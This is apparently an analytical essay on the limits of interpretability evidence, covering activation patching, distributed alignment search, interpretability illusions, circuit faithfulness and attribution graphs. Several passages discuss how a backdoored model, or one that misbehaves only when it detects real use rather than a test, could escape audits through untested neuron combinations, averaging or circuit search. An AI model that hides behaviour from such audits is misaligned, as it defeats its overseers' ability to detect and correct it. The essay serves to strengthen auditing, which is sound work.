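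By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals. But replacing their activations with the values from other capital questions changed the margin by about 1% at most. The activations were almost constant across questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing them removed a background signal that the answer depends on, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried anything specific to Paris. The random control was sound and the intervention showed that the neurons mattered, but it would have been wrong to conclude that they store the capital.

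### From the tests someone ran to every test

The premise that a network computes what an explanation says if the explanation passes every test is nearly true by definition. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines the strict form of abstraction as agreement between the network and an algorithm for every input and every intervention on the network's variables, so a single mismatch is a counterexample. It is hard to see what else "computes what the explanation says" could mean. But an auditor only ever has results for some inputs and some interventions.

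Suppose a model's output includes the term

10 · max(0, *b* + *c* + *d* − 2.5)

where *b*, *c* and *d* are internal units that each take the value 0 or 1, and all three are 0 in the base run. Copying a 1 into any one unit makes the bracket max(0, −1.5), which is 0. Copying a 1 into any two makes it max(0, −0.5), which is also 0. Copying a 1 into all three gives 10 × 0.5 = 5. An auditor who patches every unit and every pair of units therefore gets the same report as for a model without the term. The gradient at the base run is no help either, since it is zero for all three units.

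If one source input switched on all three units, its ordinary output would already show the extra 5. The worrying case is when each unit comes on for some tested input but no tested input turns on all three. The auditor then has to choose the right three units and copy their values from at least two source inputs.

The number of choices grows quickly. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that researchers often use for this work, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, or 156 components. For one base input and one fixed set of replacement values, that gives:

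| Components patched together | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| one | 156 |
| two | 12,090 |
| three | 620,620 |
| any number | about 9.1 × 10⁴⁶ |

Running every test in the last row would take around 3 × 10³⁰ years at a billion tests a second. That row counts each head as a single unit, although analysts often patch individual neurons or positions, and it covers only one pair of inputs.

These numbers make the problem look worse than it is in one respect, because nobody needs to run every test in order to estimate an average. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats an intervention score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. For a score between 0 and 1, an estimate lies within ε of the true average, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of random tests is at least

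log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An auditor needs 18,445 tests to get within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many components the model has. Random tests can also find the three-unit term much faster than a search through triples. If each component has an even chance of being in the patched set, one set in eight contains *b*, *c* and *d*. If the chance is one in ten, one set in a thousand does. Asiaee points out that changing this probability changes the claim, because fidelity under mild swaps is different from fidelity under severe ones.

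However, the replacement values also matter. Suppose each of the three units comes on for only 1% of inputs, and the auditor draws the replacement for each from a different random input. With an even chance of patching each unit, the probability of switching on all three is (0.5 × 0.01)³, or one in eight million. The 18,445 tests would then miss the term about 99.8% of the time, even though the estimate of the average would still be correct. Asiaee's method lets an evaluator concentrate on suspected failures and reweight the results so that they still describe the original distribution. This should speed up the search a good deal once the evaluator has some hint of where to look, but there may be no such hint for a hidden trigger.

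### Do trained networks contain such interactions?

A made-up term proves only that low-order tests can miss something. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that interactions are large in at least one well-studied circuit. They write the effect of patching a set of components as

effect of the set = sum of the individual effects + interactions among pairs, triples and larger subsets

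In the three-unit example, every term on the right is zero except the interaction of the triple.

The main case is a GPT-2 small circuit of 26 attention heads that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The test measured the model's margin for the right name over the wrong one. Patching a head meant replacing its output with values from prompts in which no name repeats. Patching the 26 heads lowered the margin by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads account for the difference. Patching them lowered the margin by 1.44 while the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 once the circuit was patched. An auditor who knew only about the 1.44 drop would conclude that these heads help the model find the right name, and would miss that they push the model towards the wrong one when the circuit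 is patched.

Individual heads can change roles in the same way. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that one head reduced the measure by 0.36 in the intact model but increased it by 0.24 after they disabled a group of heads that copy names. Testing heads one at a time could not have revealed this change. The researchers conclude that only a full combinatorial or recursive search is guaranteed to account for these interactions, and that such a search is intractable for current models of interest.

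The interaction between a component and the rest of the network can disappear, for instance when the later layers respond linearly to a change in the component. It tends to be small when the two prompts are very similar. It was also negligible in 99 of 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from hand-written programs to benchmark circuit-finding methods. A method could do well on those benchmarks and still miss interactions in a trained model.

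Yavuz's second study avoids the problem of untested subsets by keeping the group small. It was inspired by a demonstration in which the interpretability company Goodfire asked Qwen3-32B a riddle whose answer is Scar, the lion who kills Simba's father in *The Lion King*. Removing 18 selected neurons changed the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random ones left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. Yavuz asked how much of such a group is necessary, but tested smaller models and different neurons, so the results don't show how many of Goodfire's 18 were necessary.

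Each question required two steps, for example from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a prompt that asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"). Yavuz measured all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. The answer counts as flipped when the model scores the intermediate answer ("Simba") above the final one ("Scar").

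| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group was rarely necessary. In the Lion King case, four neurons were enough for Qwen and seven for Gemma. When two separate subsets are each enough, "these 12 neurons produce the answer" is a poor description of the mechanism, even though the intervention worked as reported. Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was low. They appeared in 13 of 15 questions with a small initial margin and 4 of 13 with a large one, but Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large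 margins after seeing some of the results.

Yavuz ran two further controls. The first showed that the selected neurons were fairly specific to their own question. Patching them typically lowered the margin on that question by 150% to 190% of its starting value, more than enough to flip the answer, but lowered it by less than 20% on other questions. In the second, filling the neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question still removed most of the margin. Part of the effect is therefore disruption of the right answer, and only part is a push towards "Simba".

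The neurons' effects mostly added up, which is the result most relevant to the three-unit worry. A subset's effect was typically about a fifth smaller than the sum of its members' effects, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs showed an interaction above the measurement threshold. Testing neurons one at a time would reveal most of what matters if this were typical of neurons in general. But Yavuz selected neurons by their individual effects, measured or estimated from gradients. That excludes units like *b*, *c* and *d*, which score zero on both, and the paper's limitations section acknowledges that the selection misses neurons that work only in combination. The experiment is also small, covering at most 11 questions per model, models with under two billion parameters, and interventions only at the last position of the prompt. Each additional neuron doubles the number of subsets, so testing every subset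 of Goodfire's 18 would take 262,144 tests per question.

### LIME and SHAP intervene too

LIME and SHAP switch input features off, which is as much an intervention as patching an attention head. Defenders of mechanistic methods often say that attribution scores, unlike causal tests, merely correlate with behaviour, but this isn't quite right. Changing *x*₂ alone at the input distinguishes *f* from *g* just as well as changing the network's internal copy of *x*₂. SHAP makes that input change, but loses the evidence when it averages the results.

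*Causal Abstraction* makes the overlap precise by defining how well an explanation fits a model in terms of three choices: how to compare two states, which interventions to test and with what probability, and how to summarise the results. LIME's measure of fit is a special case that tests only inputs near the one under study, all with equal probability. Patching studies test interventions on the model's internals, but usually leave out most combinations of them. On this view, the two kinds of method differ in which interventions they test.

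*Causal Abstraction* nevertheless argues for a further difference. LIME ignores the steps between input and output by design, and sampling more inputs would not change that. The earlier example used two networks, one computing (*a* + *b*)² and the other *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*². Suppose *a* = *b* = 1 in the base run and *a* = 2, *b* = 3 in the source run. Copying the middle term from the source run into the second network gives 1 + 12 + 1 = 14. The first network's only intermediate value is the sum, and copying that gives 5² = 25. An internal test can therefore distinguish two models that give the same output for every input.

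But two models that behave identically on every possible input are equally safe, so this advantage is more useful to a scientist than to an auditor. Internal access helps an auditor when it can replace an input they can't write. Suppose a model misbehaves only when some internal variable indicates that the prompt comes from real use and not from a test. The auditor may be unable to write a prompt that passes for real use, but could still overwrite the variable if they knew where it was. Input attributions offer no equivalent, and this seems to me the best reason to expect mechanistic tools to do better.

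Interchange interventions only copy values from runs that the auditor has recorded. If the variable indicates "test" in all of those runs, patching leaves it unchanged, and the misbehaviour stays hidden even if the auditor patches the right site. The remaining option is to set the variable by hand to a value that no recorded run contains. If the model then misbehaves, the auditor has to work out whether some real input would have had the same effect or whether the intervention created the behaviour.

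## When an intervention produces the effect it is meant to detect

An auditor can create an unnatural state without setting any value by hand, because patching puts values copied from one real run next to values from another. If the network reacts to the combination in a way it never does in ordinary running, the patch has created the effect it was supposed to detect. Anders and colleagues attributed the fragility of gradients to directions that lead off the data, and patching may have the same weakness.

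The risk is greatest when researchers patch a direction. Many features seem to correspond to weighted combinations of activations, not to single neurons, so researchers look for a direction *v* of length 1 in the space of activations. If *h*_A and *h*_B are the states in runs A and B, patching from A into B along *v* gives

patched state = *h*_B + (*v* · *h*_A − *v* · *h*_B) *v*

This replaces the state's value along *v* with the value from run A and leaves everything perpendicular to *v* as it was in run B. A common way to find *v* is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains *v* so that the patched model gives the output expected under the analyst's hypothesis.

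### A patch through a dormant direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this search can pick out the wrong subspace. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is disconnected, meaning that it differs between the two runs but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second is dormant, meaning that the output depends on it but it has the same value in both runs. Let the state be (1, 0) in run A and (−1, 0) in run B, and let the output equal the second coordinate.

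| Copied from run A into run B | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| disconnected coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| dormant coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| the direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

In the last row, the two states have the values 1/√2 and −1/√2 along the direction. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to run B's state. The dormant coordinate goes from 0 to 1, a value it has in neither run, and the output changes even though copying the whole state has no effect.

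Makelov and colleagues also give a complete network with this property. Its hidden layer is (*x*, 0, *x*) for an input *x*, and its output, twice the second unit plus the third, equals *x*. The third unit carries the signal. Copying it from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1 gives an output of 5. Patching between the same runs along the normalised sum of the first two units gives the hidden state (3, 2, 1), so the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. An analyst who looks only at outputs can't tell which patch changed the unit that carries the signal.

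Transformers have room for many such directions. An MLP block in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 activations and then compresses them to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in the same model as it completed the sentence about Mary and John. To find the right name, the model uses a signal that encodes which name came first. Earlier work had traced this signal to attention heads and found no significant contribution from the MLP block in layer 8.

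They trained one direction in that MLP block and another just after it in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every block adds to. The table shows the percentage of the model's margin for the right name that each patch removed.

| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
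| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

No part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so for the residual-stream direction Makelov and colleagues removed the part that three important attention heads ignore. This made little difference. The MLP direction, by contrast, lost most of its effect when they removed its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP block slightly increased the margin for the right name. They also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random matrices, so the success of such a direction is poor evidence of anything the block has learned. Some saliency maps are poor evidence of what a model has learned for a similar reason.

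They found a stronger version of this in factual recall. In the larger GPT-2 XL, patching a learned direction in an MLP block could make the model output Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part, and patching the whole block had a negligible effect.

This also bears on ROME, which edits facts by making a small change to the weights of one MLP block. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits by intervening along a single direction. Without the disconnected part, every intervention scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new fact. This would explain why other researchers had managed to edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them. A successful edit does not show where the model stores the fact.

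### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

Their best argument applies the disconnected-part test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it ignores any change in which these two contributions cancel. The third unit's direction is partly of this kind:

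(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first vector on the right is disconnected. Without it, the patch from *x* = 5 into *x* = 1 gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction fails the test. Wu and colleagues argue that a faithful direction will often have a disconnected part, because nothing prevents the states that inputs produce in a layer from lying partly along directions that later layers ignore.

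Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy network are artificial, because the coordinates of its hidden layer can be rotated so that the illusory direction carries the signal. But in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of an MLP block with those of other components. They think this would make explanations worse, since attention heads and MLP blocks appear to have different functions.

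Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, while the unpatched model gets 91.6% of the prompts right, so they regard the search as a failure. They also argue that the margin can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin halves but the prediction stays the same. In the factual-recall experiment, each direction was derived from a single pair of facts, and it may encode only "return this answer". They would train a direction on many facts and test it on others, and would regard an effect that survived such tests as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

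The objection about single pairs is good, but it does not apply to the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates. The objection about the size of the effect is weaker than it looks, because several components in a network often contribute to the same function, and intervening on three of them would change the prediction if each intervention removed half of the margin.

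The reply shows that a disconnected part can't define an illusion, but it doesn't explain the result for the whole MLP block. In the toy network, copying the whole hidden layer gives 5, as it should, while in GPT-2 small, copying the whole block moved the margin in the wrong direction. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that the block contains two real signals that cancel, because similar directions should exist in every MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and because the block's own weights don't seem to matter. It would be strange if all of these blocks contained useful signals that happened to cancel.

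The two groups agree more than their wording suggests. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues found that the MLP activations carry hardly any information about name position and that the signal emerges mainly from the attention heads. Both groups also accept that patching some direction in the block affects the output. An auditor who asks which part of the model tracks the names needs the first fact and can easily draw the wrong conclusion from the second.

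### Why a part can do more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz turn this dispute into something that researchers can measure. Write Δ for the change in a state from the base run to the source run and *w* for the gradient of the output with respect to that state, taken halfway between the two. To first order, which means ignoring curvature, adding a vector *u* to the state changes the output by *w* · *u*. Patching along a direction *d* of length 1 adds (*d* · Δ)*d*, so its effect is

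*e*(*d*) ≈ (*w* · *d*)(*d* · Δ)

Now take a full set of perpendicular directions *d*₁ to *d*ₙ. Their contributions to Δ add up to Δ itself, and therefore

*e*(*d*₁) + … + *e*(*d*ₙ) ≈ *w* · Δ

The right-hand side is the effect of copying the whole state. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction. In the two-coordinate example, Δ is (2, 0) and *w* is (0, 1), so copying the whole state has no effect. The direction (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of 1 and its perpendicular, (1, −1)/√2, has an effect of −1, which are the two cancelling signals of the alternative reading.

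The direction with the largest effect lies midway between *w* and Δ. If the angle between them is θ (less than 90°), its effect is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times that of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle at the last state before the output, for tasks with two possible answers, and found a median of 79.7°. Most of the model's own change of state is therefore perpendicular to *w*, the direction that the output depends on. At that angle the formula gives about 3.3, so a method that rewards larger effects has a lot to gain from tilting its direction away from Δ and towards *w*.

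The usual version of DAS rewards larger effects because its training objective, cross-entropy, keeps improving as the patched model becomes more confident in the source answer. Across fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, the median effect of patching the learned direction at the last state was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of patching the whole state, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained again from the same initial directions and changed only the objective, using a squared error that penalises any departure from the whole-state effect. This brought the median effect to within 3% of the whole-state effect.

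The same thing happened further inside the network, in tests on six smaller models. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In one movie-review task, copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer 9% as far as changing the entire input did, while patching along the learned direction moved it 86% as far. Holding the attention patterns at their values from the base run removed nearly all of the extra effect. The patch had worked mainly by changing how much later positions attended to others, which copying the verb's real state barely changed.

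At 4,300 of the locations, whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence, but DAS still produced one. The median DAS effect at these locations was 4% of the effect of changing the whole input, though a tenth exceeded 43%. These effects again depended on the training objective. Training with a squared error that targeted each location's whole-state effect produced directions with about that effect.

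These results give reason to doubt that a larger effect is stronger evidence. On *CausalGym*, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating features, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Much of that lead may come from training DAS to produce a large effect, not from locating the feature more accurately.

But comparing a direction with the whole state only checks the size of the direction's effect. The illusory direction in the three-unit network passes because it has the same effect as the whole hidden layer. The comparison would flag the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated with several other tests, because its effect is larger than that of the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%). An auditor still needs a way to check whether the patched network behaves as it ordinarily does.

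### Leaving the natural states

Rejecting every patch that produces an unnatural state would rule out a great deal of ordinary research, because such states are very common. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric reason in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the states for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough patches, some will land outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. Grant, Han and colleagues also found that three common methods, including DAS, produce states that diverge from natural ones in practice.

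Many of these divergences are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix *W*, adding a vector *u* with *Wu* = 0 changes nothing that follows. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the patch is meant to support. For example, the same *u* could mislead someone studying the individual multiplications inside *W*.

A divergence is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in ordinary runs. In one example from Grant and colleagues, a small network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive, and the sum is always zero for class-B inputs. The analyst adds the average difference between the two classes to a class-B state. The sum rises to 0.5 and the decision changes to A, which appears to confirm that the average difference encodes the class. However, all of the 0.5 comes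 from the third unit, which is zero for every natural input of either class. When Grant and colleagues moved the patched state back among the natural class-A states, the decision no longer changed.

A patch can also seem safe in one context and give an unexpected result in another. In an extended version of the same network, the patch produced class A as long as a separate context signal was below 0.75. When the signal was between 0.75 and 1, the patch produced a third class, C, although the signal alone never produces C in that range. Grant and colleagues note that nobody can test every context. They propose adding a penalty to DAS that keeps patched states closer to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence without lowering DAS's accuracy. They don't claim that it removes every hidden pathway.

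In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models and made sure that they were inactive on every benchmark prompt. By switching the pathways off, they could tell exactly which successful patches had relied on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions and tested whether the distance from a patched state to the nearest natural states could identify those patches.

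Distance from natural states did not reliably identify the patches that succeeded through a planted pathway. Each distance measure was scored by how often it ranked such a patch as farther from natural states than one that succeeded properly, so guessing would score 0.5. Two standard measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about choosing "he" or "she", and neither scored above 0.62 on any task. The patches that relied on planted pathways were, if anything, closer to natural states than the others.

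Testing further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen reran each patched model while restricting later units to the values they take in ordinary runs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when a pathway pushed individual units out of their normal range, but 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. A refinement that also checks combinations helped in several cases but not all.

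Successful patches seem to rely on abnormal values only rarely in unaltered models. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on units outside their normal range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successful patches on a subject–verb agreement task depended on such units, but only after Liu and Chen had prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These low figures are compatible with the large excesses that Tanyel and Ayvaz found, because a patch along one direction never changes the state by more than copying the whole state would, so it can have an excessive effect without making any single value abnormal.

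### When any mapping is allowed

Staying among natural states is not enough either if the analyst has too much freedom in choosing what to patch. Suppose a network receives two digits, *a* and *b*, and outputs the last digit of their sum. Its first layer only stores the digits. An analyst wants to test the false claim that this layer has already computed the answer, and uses a mapping that rewrites its state as

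(*a*, *b*) → (last digit of *a* + *b*, *b*)

This loses no information, since the analyst can recover *a* from the new pair. If the base input is (3, 4) and the source input is (2, 6), the mapping turns them into (7, 4) and (8, 6). Copying the first entry from the source gives (8, 4), which translates back to the state (4, 4), and the network correctly outputs 8. The mapping did the addition, yet the claim passes this test for every pair of inputs, and every patched state is one that a real input produces.

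Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind. As Tanyel and Ayvaz summarise it, causal abstraction becomes vacuous when the mapping between a network's states and an algorithm's variables is unrestricted. Grant and colleagues add that the result assumes, among other things, a sufficiently powerful non-linear mapping.

Allowing only simple mappings helps, but it doesn't solve the problem completely. DAS, for example, allows only rotations of the activations, which could not have computed the last digit of the sum from two stored numbers. But according to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues noticed that even linear mappings sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the mapping has learned part of the task. The excesses that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured required only a single direction.

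### How this compares with gradients off the data

The geometry is the same in both cases, because ordinary data do not determine how a network responds in directions along which the data do not vary. In the two-coordinate example, the gradient of the output with respect to the state is (0, 1), entirely along the dormant coordinate. An analyst who used this gradient as an attribution score for the activations would attribute the output entirely to the coordinate that never changes, the same mistake as an analyst who relied on the patch.

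The cause of the error differs, however. A gradient is a fixed formula, so anyone who wants a misleading heat map has to alter the model, as Anders and colleagues did. DAS searches for a direction, and it can find a misleading one in a model that nobody has tampered with. Both problems occur together when Liu and Chen plant pathways in models and then train DAS on them. In the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed individual units out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on those pathways.

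| | Input gradient | Patch along a learned direction |
|---|---|---|
| What ordinary data leave open | the slope in directions off the data | the response to unnatural internal states |
| How a misleading report arises | someone alters the model | the analyst's own search, even in an honest model |
| Reference for the size of an effect | none for the gradient | the effect of copying the whole state |
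| Check for unnatural states | compare altered inputs with real ones | also compare later internal states with ordinary runs |

The closest thing to a whole-state reference in attribution methods is the rule that SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores must add up to the total change in the output. These methods satisfy the rule by construction, so their scores added up correctly for both thermometer models and did not distinguish them. Comparing a learned patch with the whole state is informative because the patch can fail the comparison.

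Analysts can also check whether inputs are natural, and some defences against manipulated attributions work this way. But they can't use inputs and outputs alone to follow an alteration through the network and see whether it causes anything unusual. Liu and Chen's downstream test does this, so it requires access to the internal states.

Testing a network outside its data distribution is therefore a source of error in patching too, but it explains only part of the problem. The digit example involves no unnatural state, and Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by changing the DAS training objective. Patches with no learned parameters avoid the selection problem but can still disturb the network, as setting Yavuz's neurons to zero did.

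### States that the model never reaches

A dormant pathway may not be part of what a model computes. The three-unit network outputs twice its second unit plus its third. Suppose another version ignores the second unit. Any input *x* produces the same hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*) and the same output in both, so they differ only when someone intervenes on the second unit. The strict definition of causal abstraction requires agreement under every intervention, so by that definition they compute different things. But someone who wants to know how the network gets from an input to an output has no reason to distinguish them, because every step of every run is identical. They are also equally safe as long as nobody edits the weights or activations, but editing methods such as ROME can work through dormant pathways.

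This verdict depends on knowing that no input can activate the second unit, which is easy to prove here because its incoming weight is zero. Liu and Chen's planted units also look dormant on every benchmark prompt. But each switches on when a certain internal quantity passes a threshold between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations above its highest benchmark value, and a slightly unusual prompt might well do that. Such a unit resembles the extra term in the thermometer model *g*, which is zero until one of the thermometers breaks. If a real input can produce the state that activates such a unit, the difference is computational by any standard, and it may be what the auditor is looking for.

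An auditor can't tell from a successful patch whether the state is unreachable or merely not yet reached. Relying on the downstream test to decide could be a mistake, because it restricts later units to the values they take in recorded runs. If a backdoor's trigger is missing from those runs, the test would silence the backdoor along with the artefacts. A researcher who wants to describe ordinary behaviour can discard everything the test flags, but an auditor should treat the same results as leads and search for an input that produces the suspicious state without any intervention. Finding one would show that the state is reachable. A failed search would leave the question open unless the auditor can prove from the weights that no such input exists. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether inputs could activate the routes that their learned directions used.

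## Do circuit explanations identify one mechanism?

The patching problems discussed so far concern single interventions. Most mechanistic explanations combine the results of many interventions into a circuit, which adds two sources of error. Researchers usually find a circuit using prompts for one task, so the explanation may not hold for other prompts. They also usually judge the circuit by an average score, which can hide variation between prompts.

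### Faithfulness and the remainder

To define a circuit, researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and each edge carries one node's output to a later node. A circuit *C* is a subset of the edges. To test it, they run the model on a prompt while every edge outside *C* carries the value it would have on a second prompt, from which the relevant information has been removed. If *p* is the full model's probability for each possible next token *t*, and *p*_C is the probability in the altered run, the error on that prompt is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

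KL(*p* ‖ *p*_C) = Σₜ *p*(*t*) log(*p*(*t*) / *p*_C(*t*))

This error is zero when the two runs give the same probabilities, and it is large when the circuit assigns very low probability to the model's most likely token. A circuit is faithful if its error is small, usually on average over the task's prompts. The remainder is everything in the model outside the circuit.

ACDC, an automated search method, goes through the edges of a model's graph and removes each one whose replacement changes the output by less than a threshold. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied it to Pythia-1.4b, a language model whose graph has 80,581 edges. With a threshold of 0.00063, ACDC kept 2.6% of the edges. Each removal changed the output very little, but together the roughly 78,000 removals left the circuit with an average error of 0.50.

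The score also depends on how strictly the test switches off the rest of the model. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component that contributes at least one edge to the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected edges. For one small set of edges in Pythia-1.4b, accuracy was about 12% under the strict test and about 97% under the lenient one. An auditor who sees a list of attention heads with a score of 97% might conclude that the selected edges produce that accuracy, when most of it comes from edges outside the circuit.

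### Good averages and bad prompts

A circuit with an error of 0.05 on each of 100 prompts has the same average error as one that is perfect on 99 of them and has an error of 5 on the other. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such rare, large failures by examining the worst cases for three circuits that other researchers had published. Two of the circuits are in GPT-2 small. One performs the task about Mary and John, in which the model has to name the person who receives a gift, and the other completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year. The third is in a four-layer model and predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

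They calculated the error for a million pairs of prompts per task. In the table, the two prompts in each pair have the same incidental details, such as the object and the place in the gift sentences, as in the original studies.

| Circuit | Average error | 99th percentile | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift recipient | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Python parameter | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

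The circuit for years holds up well, since its top answers were valid years even on its worst prompts. But on each of the gift circuit's ten worst prompts, the full model predicted the recipient and the circuit predicted the giver. These prompts were ordinary sentences from the task, about someone giving a necklace or a basketball.

The gift circuit's average error rose from 0.59 to 5.15 when the second prompt could also mention a different object and place. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso consider this a fair test, because the published explanation of the circuit gives no role to the object or the place. However, mixing activations from two unrelated sentences may put the network into unnatural states, so the matched pairs are safer evidence.

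They suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when the sentence mentions something romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. The pattern doesn't always hold, since four of the ten worst mixed pairs were about giving a basketball. Whatever triggers the failures, the parts outside the circuit must contribute to them, because the circuit run differs from the ordinary run only in the values of those parts.

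Later circuits may well do better than these three, which date from 2022 and 2023, but they will not remove a limit of worst-case testing. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show that 1,049 independent samples are enough to put an upper bound on the 99th percentile of the error with 95% confidence. No comparable sample size bounds the largest error, and a backdoor whose trigger appears in one prompt in a million would lie far beyond the 99th percentile.

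### Error terms in attribution graphs

Some newer methods report part of the remainder. The best-known example is the attribution graph, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's MLP blocks using many features meant to be easier to interpret than neurons. Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer model, the replacement model built with the largest transcoder matched the original's most likely next token on only about half of a varied set of prompts.

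To explain a particular prompt, they therefore add error terms. Simplifying to one MLP block, let *h*₀ be the state that enters the block on that prompt, *m*(*h*₀) the block's real output and *t*(*h*₀) the transcoder's output. The error term is

*e* = *m*(*h*₀) − *t*(*h*₀)

They hold *e* and the attention patterns from the original run fixed, so that the replacement model reproduces the original output exactly on this prompt. The attribution graph then shows how much the input tokens, features and error terms contribute to one another and to the output.

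The exact match is not evidence that the graph is right, because *t*(*h*₀) + *e* equals *m*(*h*₀) whatever the transcoder does. A transcoder that always returned zero would also match, and *e* would contain the whole computation. SHAP scores add up correctly for a similar reason. Better evidence comes from small error terms, and from altering features in the original model and checking whether it responds as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues ran such checks. They also acknowledge that a transcoder can reproduce a model's activations accurately without using the same mechanism, a problem of "mechanistic faithfulness" that even perfect reconstruction on the transcoder's training data would not rule out.

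The two thermometer models show how that could happen. Suppose one MLP block computes *f* = *x*₁ and another computes *g* = *x*₁ + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)², and someone trains a transcoder for each on data in which the readings always agree. Both transcoders can learn to return *x*₁. The error terms are then zero on every data point, and the two blocks get the same graph. If the second thermometer breaks and the readings are 3 and 1, the transcoder for *g* returns 3 while the block returns 7, so an error term of 4 appears. An auditor can tell from the error term that the graph is missing something at this input, but can't trace where the 4 came from, because the graph has no arrows leading into error terms.

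### How two models can share one circuit

A circuit search can similarly fail to distinguish two models. Suppose they are identical except for an extra component in the second that responds to a trigger. If the component stays inactive on all the task's prompts and in all the patched runs, ACDC measures no effect from its edges and removes them. Both models then get the same circuit and the same score. This failure is due to locality, and a wider range of prompts might prevent it.

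Averaging can hide the component even when the prompts include its trigger. Suppose an edge has no effect on 999 of 1,000 prompts and changes the output by 0.5 on the other one. Its average effect is 0.0005, below the threshold of 0.00063 used for Pythia-1.4b, so ACDC would remove it. Yet its effect on that one prompt is as large as the finished circuit's average error.

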